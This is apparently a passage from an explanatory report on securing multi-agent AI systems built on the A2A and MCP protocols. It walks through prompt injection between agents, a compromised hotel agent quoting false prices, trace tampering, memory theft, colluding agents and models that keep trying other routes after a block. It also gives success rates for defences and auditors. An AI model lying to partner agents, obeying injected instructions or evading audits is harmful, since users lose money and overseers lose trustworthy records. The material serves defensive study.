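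A2A makes these checks harder to automate. AGNTCY points out that an A2A request has no field naming the skill or operation the client wants. The receiving agent works this out from the message, so a program that enforces permissions has no fixed name to compare with its rules. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, because otherwise a client could grant itself new ones by declaring them.

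Short-lived credentials limited to one task reduce what a thief can do with a stolen token. A token for a hotel booking might allow one charge of up to €200, name the task it belongs to and expire after ten minutes. The hotel agent could misuse it only during those ten minutes. If the token also worked only for an agent holding the payment agent's private key, the hotel agent's copy would be useless. Short-lived tokens increase traffic to the login server, and a token may expire before a slow booking finishes.

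A2A does not supply such tokens. It lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation, but leaves others to define what the resulting credential covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has published an example of a token tied to a task, but its identity service does not yet issue such tokens. Meanwhile, companies can keep credentials out of the chain. Ghumare advises delivering them over a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain can read a credential passed along it.

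The planner can also send only the data each step needs, and hold back the passport number until it has confirmed that the hotel requires it. This limits a theft to the data already sent, but it cannot protect data the hotel does need. Deciding what each agent should see also takes work. Engineers at Microsoft describe a coordinator that routes requests to specialist agents owned by different teams, where conversations run over many turns and must keep their context. An agent that receives too little may ask again or book the wrong room.

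Together, these limits leave the attacker with one traveller's booking details and a token that soon expires, instead of a passport number and lasting access to an account. None of them prevents the false price, because an offer of €180 is within the traveller's budget and the token's limit, and the hotel agent has permission to make offers.

### Screening, sandboxing and rate limits

Screening software examines messages before a model reads them. It can check that a reply has the expected structure, such as a number in the price field, and use a classifier to look for hidden instructions. If the planner accepts only a price, dates and a booking reference, an attacker has little room to insert a command. But a false price of €180 would still pass the structure check, and a polite request for a passport number may look the same as one from any other hotel.

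Screening can also make an agent much less useful. In the tests reported in *Kairos* (2026), injections achieved the attacker's goal 47.0% of the time without a defence, and the agent completed 82.7% of its ordinary tasks. Defences that changed only the prompt kept the agent useful but barely reduced the attacks' success rate. A detector reduced it, but the agent then completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. *Kairos* proposes a system that enforces security where the agent's actions reach other systems. With this system, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks. Such a system would probably still let the planner accept the false offer, because booking rooms is the planner's job.

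A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can reach only approved files, programs and network addresses. If the hotel agent's reply tricked the planner into running harmful code, the sandbox would keep that code away from the travel company's other systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested four agents and found that sandboxing blocked all the attacks it was meant to stop when developers had implemented it correctly. However, all four agents leaked one user's data to another and sent messages without authorisation. A sandbox does little to prevent such failures when the agent needs access to messages and user data to do its work.

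Rate limits are the most direct defence against repeated pauses. The planner could allow three pauses and ten minutes per booking, then try another hotel. However, an attacker can stay just below the limits, and limits that suit a single room may interrupt a complicated group booking. Rate limits also don't stop a lie that takes only one message.

### Asking the traveller

The planner could ask the traveller to approve the booking before it pays. Human approval works well against actions the user never wanted, such as the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration. In this case, however, the attacker wrote the information the traveller sees, which describes a room in Paris for €180. That is exactly what the traveller asked for, so they approve it.

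Approval is harder still when the request comes from an agent further down the chain. A2A lets an authorisation request pass up through several agents to a person. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the person would see a request that seems to come from the planner, with no verified record of which agent made it. AGNTCY argues that the person needs to see both the original goal and the specific action, because neither alone is enough to judge the request. Its approval system sends a notification to the person's device that names the calling agent, the agent it is calling and the tool.

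Frequent requests also take up the traveller's time and attention, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as a non-refundable payment. Even then, the traveller could discover the lie only by checking the price against a source that the hotel agent does not control.

### Fourteen attack routes and four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured several of these defences together. Paul and Nandy built a system for analysing financial documents with six agents: an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it through 14 routes, with 50 attempts per route, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All three models are now old, and the paper reports the highest success rate among them.

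Three of the attack routes use direct input from the user, four use tool output, four use messages between agents, and three manipulate the orchestrator's coordination. At first, the agents' only protection was standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added message signing, screening, role-based limits on tools, and a monitor for unusual communication.

| Protection | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
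|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With screening | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure is the average of the top row, weighted by the number of routes in each group. The same calculation for the bottom row gives a lower figure than the one they report:

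(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

They do not explain the difference, but the reduction is large either way.

The defences added little delay. Signing took 3 milliseconds per message and screening took 12, so a job with 15 messages took 225 milliseconds longer, or 4.7%. False alarms may matter more, because the screening classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of 15 messages, about 29% of ordinary jobs would have at least one message flagged by mistake.

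### How signing cut injection by 91%

The fall from 31% to 2.8% for messages between agents is the study's most surprising result. One of the four routes in that group is a compromised agent that puts instructions in its replies. Signing should not stop such an agent, because it can sign its own replies, as the hotel agent does.

The test design probably explains this result. Paul and Nandy assume that the attacker controls content the agents process, but not the agents themselves. The receiving agents set aside any unsigned message, and Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to injected instructions that "cannot forge valid signatures". That reasoning holds only if the malicious messages entered the system from outside, without passing through an agent's signing software. If an honest agent reads a poisoned document and repeats the instruction, its software would sign the result like any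 other message.

Another result suggests that most of the test messages were unsigned. One of the four routes uses long messages to push important instructions out of the receiver's context. It succeeded 28% of the time, and Paul and Nandy do not list it among the routes that signing prevents. If signing had not affected this route and had reduced the other three to zero, the group's average success rate would still have been 28% / 4 = 7%. The reported 2.8% is possible only if signing also blocked most of these long messages, as it would if they were unsigned.

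The 91% reduction is therefore good evidence that signing stops forged messages inside a system, but it doesn't show much about attacks from an agent in the system that has been compromised. For the compromised hotel agent, the 31% measured without signing is probably a better estimate than the 2.8% measured with it.

The result for role-limited tools is closer to the hotel example. Paul and Nandy report that these limits stopped every observed attempt by an agent to use a tool outside its role, yet injection between agents stayed at 31%. The agents still accepted bad instructions, but the limits restricted which tools they could use to carry them out.

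All these rates may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Paul and Nandy revised failed attacks to get past the agents' standing instructions, but used a fixed set of attacks against the new defences. They cite a review in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

### Which layer stops an attack

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, an October 2026 study by Yuelin Han, records everything that passes between an agent's software and its model to distinguish attacks the model recognised from attacks other software blocked. An overall success rate does not show this difference.

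In Han's experiment, a client with a valid A2A login tried to persuade an agent to install a program that would run commands sent directly by the attacker. Once the program was running, the attacker no longer needed the agent. Han combined three agent programs with five models and ran each of three versions of the attack 20 times on every combination, for a total of 900 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
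|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so 27% is not an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed. The comparison between the model and the agent's software is more useful. The model fully complied in 325 runs, and the software then blocked only 82 of them, about a quarter. After a block, the model often tried to get the same result in another way that the rules did not cover.

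The same five models behaved very differently in the three agent programs:

| Agent program | Label on messages received over A2A | Model refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Warns that the sender is untrusted | 69% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | States only that the message came over A2A | 35% | 24% |
| Claude Code | None | 46% | 45% |

Han tested the labels using the attack version and model for which Hermes differed most from the other two programs. With its usual warning, Hermes resisted all 20 attacks. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, 60% succeeded. Adding a warning to text from tools cut the success rate from 95% to zero. When Han planted a memory of an earlier successful attack, 35% of new attacks succeeded, and a warning on stored memories cut that to zero.

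Han chose the case where these effects were likely to be largest. Each condition also had only 20 runs, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Han found that a one-sentence warning could decide whether an attack succeeded. Paul and Nandy conclude that defences in the prompt are inadequate, because four of their six agents broke their limits despite standing instructions. *Kairos* also found little benefit from prompt-level defences. Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. A stranger's request to install a program is easy to recognise as dangerous once the model knows where it came from. Han's attacker also did not rewrite the attacks to overcome the warnings.

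The studies also report different results for blocking actions, but they tested different kinds of control. Paul and Nandy's agents never received access to tools outside their roles, which stopped every attempt. In Han's test, the agents' software stopped only a quarter of attempts, and many of its rules blocked one way of doing something but left others open. It is safer to give the hotel agent no access to payment records than to give it access and try to list every misuse.

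Adding a warning label takes almost no effort, so the planner might as well attach one to every reply from another company. The label could help the planner's model ignore a hidden instruction, but it would not help the model detect that a room quoted at €180 actually costs €240.

### The changes that A2ABreak proposes

The planner and the hotel company cannot fix every weakness by themselves. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi and colleagues propose ownership checks for contexts, signed statements about skills and a verifiable delegation chain. Every request for authorisation would have to carry a signed token naming the original user and each agent in the chain. The resulting credential would work only with its intended service and only for the agent that holds a particular key.

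These three changes passed the formal checks in *A2ABreak*. Lotfi and colleagues checked contexts and skills with Alloy, a program that searches for cases that break a stated rule. They checked the delegation chain with TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes step by step, and a checker that explores the possible sequences of steps. The results are good evidence that the ideas work as designed, but an implementation could still contain mistakes. Lotfi and colleagues leave checking their other proposals and compatibility with existing software to future work.

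The delegation chain would do the most to contain the compromised hotel agent, because the agent could no longer reuse a copied credential. Context ownership would not help, since the hotel agent enforces that rule itself and the attacker controls it. A statement about the agent's booking skill would remain valid after the break-in.

Others have worked on the same gap. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2025) proposed recording the chain of calls inside a token, but only within trusted domains, so it might not cover a travel company and an unrelated hotel. The draft expired in April 2026. A July draft published through the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, describes how to apply existing login and authorisation standards to agents and where those standards fall short.

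### What A2A has adopted

A2A's Python software development kit already records who owns each task, which supports the permission check that version 1.0 requires. According to AGNTCY, the working draft of the specification clarifies that pausing a task for authorisation does not itself authorise anything. A credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

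The project has resisted a general authorisation rule for contexts. In March 2026, amit-raut proposed an optional ownership check for the Python kit. A reviewer replied that the authorisation model for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer", although the kit could make it easier to add one. In April, a project member said that the kit does not use context identifiers to store or fetch data, and that an agent that does can use the logged-in user's identity to make its own check. The same member had corrected several bad patterns in the project's sample code, which suggests that even people close to A2A found this easy to get wrong. Another part of amit-raut's proposal, a check on the addresses in Agent Cards, moved to a separate change.

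That exchange took place before *A2ABreak* appeared in September, and Lotfi and colleagues reported no adopted fix for the context and identity problems.

### The July 2026 revision of MCP

MCP has changed more than A2A. Under the previous version, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server issued a session identifier that the client attached to every later request. The MCP project removed both on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to keep information between requests, such as a half-finished booking, can issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls.

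The revision also tightened several security rules. A client must check which login server a response came from, and it cannot reuse its credentials with a different login server. Each request now names the tool in its header, so a gateway can enforce permissions without interpreting the message; A2A does not allow this. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the client, which the Model Context Protocol project had previously only recommended. A hostile server can therefore no longer prompt the user when no request is in progress, but it can still ask an unnecessary question during a booking.

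Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revised MCP specification moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the devices on which agents run. The main example is the handle, which is part of the conversation, whereas the old session identifier travelled in the header, where the model did not normally see it. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal a handle, then use that handle to reach someone else's booking. Kale recommends that servers validate handles on every request.

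A stolen handle is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the server accepts it from anyone. If the hotel's server checks that the caller owns the booking, a thief can do no more with the handle than with a booking reference but no guest login. The protocol leaves this check to developers, so Kale is right that the work falls to them.

Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) found a clearer case in the Tasks extension, which handles long-running jobs. The accepted proposal listed four security points, including a requirement that servers check, on every request about a task, that the client had permission to access it. The published specification omits that requirement but keeps the other three points word for word. A server could therefore follow the extension's text and still let anyone with a task's identifier read its results, cancel it or respond to its requests for input.

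Mindgard thinks the omission was accidental and has reported it to the maintainers. MCP's main specification already tells servers to ensure that "no data is returned to unauthorized parties", which arguably covers the same problem. But Mindgard reads that passage as being about whether a token was meant for the server, and a developer could easily read it the same way.

Mindgard recommends tying every task to the logged-in user and returning the same error whether a task belongs to someone else or does not exist, so that an attacker cannot use the error to find real tasks. Ghumare gives the same advice for A2A. But some servers have no login. The Tasks proposal acknowledges that for these servers the task identifier is the only defence, because the session that a task might once have been tied to no longer exists.

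## Detecting an attack and finding the agent responsible

Suppose the traveller arrives in Paris and finds that the €180 room costs €240. The hotel agent may have lied, a supplier may have given it an old price, or the travel planner may have misread a correct offer. The planner has a record of its messages with the hotel agent, and the hotel agent has a record of its messages with its suppliers, but nobody has a record of the whole chain.

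### Why ordinary logs do not settle the question

The companies could pool their logs, but each could first edit its own. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that ordinary debugging logs cannot prove who wrote each entry, in what order events happened, or that nothing is missing. In their simulation of a facility run by robots, forged entries in an unsigned log led the analysis to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials. When every message carried a signature, the forged entries failed verification and did not change the verdicts.

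A2A has an optional extension for tracing work. Google's *A2A Extensions* explains that each agent lists the tools and agents it called, and that these lists can be nested to show the whole workflow. But each agent reports its own steps, so a dishonest hotel agent could leave one out. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In February, the US standards agency NIST (2026) was still asking companies how they handle agent auditing and non-repudiation, which means having proof that prevents someone from later denying an action.

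Even a complete and accurate record may not reveal which agent was responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes Who&When, a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 agent teams. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "responsible" means. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation ends in failure, and holds the agent that took it responsible. By that definition, the failure step is the planner's non-refundable payment rather than the false offer of €180, because the planner could still have checked the price elsewhere before paying. The honest planner is therefore held responsible for the failure.

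### The Verified Execution Trace

Laws and colleagues designed the Verified Execution Trace, a protocol that uses hashes and digital signatures to build one record of a task as it passes from agent to agent.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A digital signature on a text, such as an Agent Card, proves that the holder of a particular private key signed that exact text.

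Ordinary message signing protects each message separately. In the Verified Execution Trace, each message also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder earlier messages without breaking the chain:

1. The user's software creates a request with an identifier, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on the task. It signs the request and sends it to the first agent.
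2. That agent does the part of the work it can handle and describes what remains. It puts both in a new message, together with the hash of the previous message, and signs it.
3. The agent adds the signed message to the trace and sends the whole trace to the next agent, which checks it before starting work.
4. The last agent returns the result and the full trace to the user, who can pass the trace to an auditor.

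The message that agent Aᵢ sends at step i, and its signature σᵢ, are:

mᵢ = (ID, tsᵢ, i, D, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, Qc, Qr, P, H(mᵢ₋₁))

σᵢ = Sign(H(mᵢ)), with the private key of Aᵢ

Suppose the travel agents pass the trip along instead of reporting back to the planner. The planner finds free dates, the hotel agent books a room, and the flight agent books flights and replies to the traveller. The hotel agent's message, m₂, would contain these fields:

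| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | Identifier of the task | The number of the Paris trip |
| ts₂ | Time of sending | 10:04 |
| i | Step number | 2 |
| D | Deadline | 12:00 |
| A₂, A₃ | Sender and receiver | Hotel agent, flight agent |
| Qc | Work the sender completed | Room at €180 a night |
| Qr | Work that remains | Book flights |
| P | Agents allowed to take part | Planner, hotel agent, flight agent |
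| H(m₁) | Hash of the previous message | Fingerprint of the planner's message |

Before accepting the task, the flight agent checks that:

- the hotel agent's signature is valid or, in the stricter full-trace mode, that every signature and hash link in the trace is valid;
- the message names the right sender and receiver, and both are on the allowed list;
- the traveller signed the original request, and the identifier, deadline and allowed list have not changed since;
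- the deadline has not passed, and the time and step number are correct;
- it has not already accepted this step of this task, which stops an attacker from resending an old message.

After the task ends, the auditor checks all the signatures and hash links in the trace. It also confirms that the receiver of each message is the sender of the next, that the times and step numbers run in order, and that the last message goes to the traveller. If everything passes, a language model reads a summary of each step and looks for malicious behaviour. The summary gives the task the agent received, the work it did itself, its result and the work it passed on, along with the number of handovers and the total time.

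### Altered dates and a false price

An honest run of the Paris trip produces four messages:

| Message | From and to | Completed work | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Traveller to planner | None | A room under €200 a night, and flights |
| m₁ | Planner to hotel agent | Free dates: 3–6 May | Book the room, then the flights |
| m₂ | Hotel agent to flight agent | Room at €180 a night | Book the flights |
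| m₃ | Flight agent to traveller | Complete itinerary | None |

Now suppose the hotel has empty rooms a week later, so the hotel agent changes the dates in m₁ to 10–13 May. It writes m₂ with the hash of the original m₁ and sends the trace on. The flight agent hashes the altered m₁ and gets a different value from the one in m₂. The planner's signature is not valid for the altered message either. The flight agent rejects the trace before it books anything.

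The hotel agent could have repaired the link by putting the new hash in m₂. But it does not have the planner's private key, so it could not have forged the planner's signature on the new dates. If the flight agent checked only the hotel agent's signature, it would miss the change and book flights for the wrong week, and the auditor would find the tampering afterwards.

In another run, the hotel agent leaves m₁ unchanged. It writes and signs m₂, which gives the room price as €180, although the hotel will charge €240. The signatures are valid, the hashes match and the steps are in order, so the cryptographic checks pass. The auditor's model then has to judge the content, and nothing in the four messages contradicts the price.

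The trace becomes more useful once the traveller has the hotel's bill. The signed m₂ proves that the hotel agent quoted €180, so the company that runs the agent cannot blame the planner. But it does not show whether the agent lied or used an old price list.

### Why a broken link implicates two agents

When the flight agent reports the altered dates, the hotel agent can reply that it sent a sound trace and that the flight agent damaged it. The signed m₂ is consistent with both accounts, so only a trusted third party that had watched the exchange could tell which is true. The planner can be ruled out, because an honest hotel agent would have rejected a faulty message from it.

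The auditor therefore produces a blame set, the set of agents that could be responsible, which here contains the hotel agent and the flight agent. Laws and colleagues score each blame set on recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the set contains the malicious agent and 0 if it does not. Precision is recall divided by the number of agents in the set, so a set of two that includes the malicious agent has a precision of 50%.

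Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation scheme could distinguish a malicious agent from its honest partners over time. A malicious hotel agent would repeatedly appear in broken links, while its honest partners would also have many clean exchanges with other agents. The scheme would not help if the hotel agent always worked with the same partner.

Some violations identify a single agent. If the hotel agent changes the deadline in its message and signs the message, the signature is evidence against it. Two different messages that it signed for the same step of the same task are also evidence against it. If a task simply stops, there are again two suspects. After the deadline, the auditor asks every agent for the longest trace it has seen and blames the sender and receiver of the last recorded handover.

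### How often the auditor finds the culprit

Laws and colleagues tested the auditor on traces from their 13 attacks on AgentNet teams running on gpt-6.1-sol, which also served as the auditor.

| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | 99% | 99% |
| Intermediate falsification | 83% | 83% |
| Task rewriting | 100% | 50% |
| Trace tampering | 100% | 50% |
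| Weakest-link delegation | 92% | 92% |
| Livelock | 100% | 100% |
| Context bloat | 100% | 50% |
| Self-appointed coordinator | 100% | 50% |
| Each of the four confidentiality attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 98% | 83% |

Picking one of the four agents at random would find the culprit 25% of the time, so even the weakest result is far better than guessing. Intermediate falsification is probably the hardest to spot because the auditor's model may not be able to tell an invented fact from a real one that only the sender knew.

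The four attacks with 50% precision all changed the user's signed task or an earlier entry. Full-trace checking catches such changes while the task is running, so their 100% recall follows from the protocol's design. An attacker who knew about the protocol could instead put the misleading text in its own message and sign it, and the auditor's model would then have to recognise the attack. Average recall is still 97% without those four attacks, but the remaining attackers were not trying to avoid an audit either.

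Laws and colleagues report that the protection's cryptographic work takes milliseconds per task, which they call negligible because a normal run takes about 45 seconds. They therefore recommend full-trace checking as the default. The model's part of an audit took 3.3 seconds on average.

The auditor's instructions mattered much more than the cost. Laws and colleagues compared their own instructions with an older set adapted from Who&When, using seven of the attacks:

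| Attack | Recall with older instructions | Recall with newer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | 94% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | 92% | 99% |
| Intermediate falsification | 49% | 83% |
| Weakest-link delegation | 30% | 92% |
| Livelock | 94% | 100% |
| Theft of one agent's memories | 14% | 100% |
| Theft of every agent's memories | 78% | 100% |
| Average | 64% | 96% |

Under the older instructions, the auditor looks for the agent whose mistake led to a wrong answer. This is poorly suited to cases where an agent has stolen another's memories but the answer is correct. The auditor learns from the newer instructions that an attacker may want to cause a wrong answer, raise the cost or steal information, and that sharing facts relevant to the task is normal. Adding short descriptions of all 13 attacks raised the average only to 97%, so the auditor did not need to know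 the specific attacks in advance.

### Colluding agents and dishonest users

The protocol's guarantees apply only when malicious agents do not cooperate. Suppose the flight agent is the hotel agent's accomplice. It accepts the trace with the altered dates and passes it to a car-hire agent, which rejects it. The auditor now suspects the flight agent and the innocent car-hire agent, and the hotel agent escapes suspicion. Accomplices can also plan through a channel that the trace does not record.

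Laws and colleagues also assume that the user is honest. A traveller who wanted a refund could claim that a finished booking never arrived, which would cast suspicion on the agent that delivered it. The auditor must be trustworthy too, but its model reads text that the attacker wrote. The test traces came from runs without an auditor, so the malicious agents had no reason to try to mislead one.

A single attacker can also make an innocent agent appear responsible. Du and Chen simulated an insider that caused harm only when an innocent agent sent a normal message, which made that message a cause of the harm. The method worked in all 600 trials, but their system still cleared the innocent agent every time because it finds an agent culpable only if that agent's own signed messages broke a duty registered in advance. An auditor that checks only whose message contributed to the harm could blame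 the innocent agent.

Blaming one agent can also hide shared responsibility. In Du and Chen's experiments with teams solving maths problems, 95% to 98% of failures involved both an agent that made an error and another that had a duty to catch it. That share depends on which duties the designers assign. The traveller might hold the hotel agent responsible for the false price and the planner responsible for not checking it.

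### The unknown false-alarm rate

The auditor's instructions state that exactly one agent is malicious and tell it to choose one even if none is obviously malicious. In a run with no attack, an auditor that followed these instructions would always accuse an innocent agent. The results therefore show how well it picks out the malicious agent when there is one, but not how well it detects attacks. Its false-alarm rate when allowed to answer "none" is unknown.

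Laws and colleagues defend the design on the grounds that users need an audit only when they suspect something, for instance after a wrong answer or a slow run. But honest teams make mistakes too. The gpt-6.1-sol team got 9% of its answers wrong with no attacker. Suppose an attacker corrupts 10 of 1,000 tasks and spoils all 10 answers. Of the other 990, about 89 are also wrong. If users request an audit after every wrong answer, the share of audits that accuse an innocent agent is:

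89 / (89 + 10) ≈ 90%

The auditor's perfect results on theft are also less useful in practice because an audit depends on the user suspecting something. An agent that steals memories usually leaves the answer correct, so the user may never request the audit that would expose it.

A model may name a culprit when there is none, even if it has the option to blame nobody. Du and Chen asked language models to investigate simulated accidents that had no culprit, and offered "NONE" as an answer. The models named someone every time. They were older models with downloadable weights, and newer ones might do better.

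*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its auditor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, can label each action benign, suspicious or malicious and does not assume that an attack occurred. On workplace tasks, it detected 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of 68 safe ones. A version that inspected only selected actions detected 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked an audit request, usually one about a malicious run, and the researchers counted those runs as flagged.

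These figures measure whether a run was unsafe, not which agent in a team was responsible, so they cannot supply the measurement missing from Laws and colleagues' results. They do show that such a measurement is feasible. Laws and colleagues already had 100 clean runs for each model, which they could have given to an auditor that was free to accuse nobody.

### What a full trace reveals

Each agent in the Verified Execution Trace receives every earlier message. If the planner includes the traveller's passport number for the flight agent, the hotel agent can read it before it reaches the flight agent. Later agents also learn which companies took part, what each contributed and when, while the traveller and the auditor see everything.

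In AgentNet this adds little exposure, because each message already carries all the completed work. It would add more where a planner sends each A2A agent only the data it needs. Encrypting the passport number for the flight agent would hide it from the hotel agent, but the auditor would then need a key to inspect it.

The trace records only what agents send one another during the task, so it would not show the hotel agent selling the passport number afterwards.

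### Replacing an agent while the work continues

An audit does not complete the team's task, such as a traveller's booking. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a system that replaces a failing agent without first deciding whether it is malicious, while the rest of the team keeps working.

MA-Mesh gives every agent a proxy, a program that all its messages pass through. Before work starts, a model decides which agents should review one another's output and writes criteria for each review. In the travel example, the flight agent's proxy might check that the hotel agent has supplied usable dates. The process then works as follows:

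1. An agent produces a result, and the assigned proxies compare it with their criteria.
2. If the result falls short, the agent receives feedback and tries again.
3. If it keeps failing, or does not respond in time, a separate meta-agent creates a replacement with revised role instructions.
4. The replacement receives the original inputs but none of the failed agent's earlier conversation, so errors in that conversation do not carry over.

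Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. The first changed an agent's role instructions, the second changed its task instructions so that it would produce plausible work with specific errors, and the third altered its output before other agents read it. Each agent had a 20% chance of being a target. The teams wrote desktop programs and web applications, and the table shows the average share of software tests that their programs passed. RTADev and C+I are earlier systems that also review and correct agents' work.

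| Attack | Desktop: MA-Mesh | RTADev | C+I | Web: MA-Mesh | RTADev | C+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 66% | 68% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Role instructions | 64% | 29% | 7% | 48% | 11% | 15% |
| Task instructions | 53% | 49% | 9% | 54% | 18% | 6% |
| Altered output | 52% | 20% | 4% | 44% | 8% | 4% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that MA-Mesh led C+I by an average of 45 percentage points under attack. RTADev did better than C+I in five of the six comparisons, and MA-Mesh's lead over RTADev was smaller but still large, at about 30 points. MA-Mesh and RTADev were close, though, when the attack changed the task instructions for desktop programs.

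The researchers also tested accidental failures by stopping agents at random and scrambling their instructions or output. With all three problems at once, MA-Mesh passed 50% of the web tests. It passed 18% without the peer reviews and 4% without replacing agents, so noticing a fault helped little unless the system could also replace the agent.

Running a crashed agent again worked nearly as well as MA-Mesh, passing 46% of the tests on the web tasks compared with 54% for MA-Mesh. When an injected instruction trapped the agent in repetitive output, running it again passed only 13%, because the instruction was still there, while MA-Mesh passed 58%.

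MA-Mesh often replaces agents that nobody has tampered with. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, it found 83% of the agents with scrambled instructions. Its F1 score of 59% implies a precision of about 46%, so more than half the agents it flagged were unaffected. A mistaken replacement wastes time and money, but it does less harm than a false accusation against a company.

In these tests, the system cost about $0.17 per task, compared with $0.18 for RTADev and $0.20 for C+I, and it finished faster than both. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, which is now old. Using GPT-5.4 in the proxies raised the share of desktop tests passed under scrambled instructions from 65% to 75%, but also raised the cost from $0.19 to $1.62.

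MA-Mesh suits a team whose agents all belong to one company. A fresh copy helps there because the attacker has corrupted an agent's instructions or output, not the company that runs it. The travel planner cannot create a new version of another company's hotel agent, and even if it could, an attacker inside that company would still control the prices. The planner would have to switch to a different hotel company. Lee and colleagues also assume that the proxies and the meta-agent stay available, so an attacker who disabled them could stop the recovery. Replacing an agent does not undo what it has already done, so the traveller would still need a refund for a non-refundable room.
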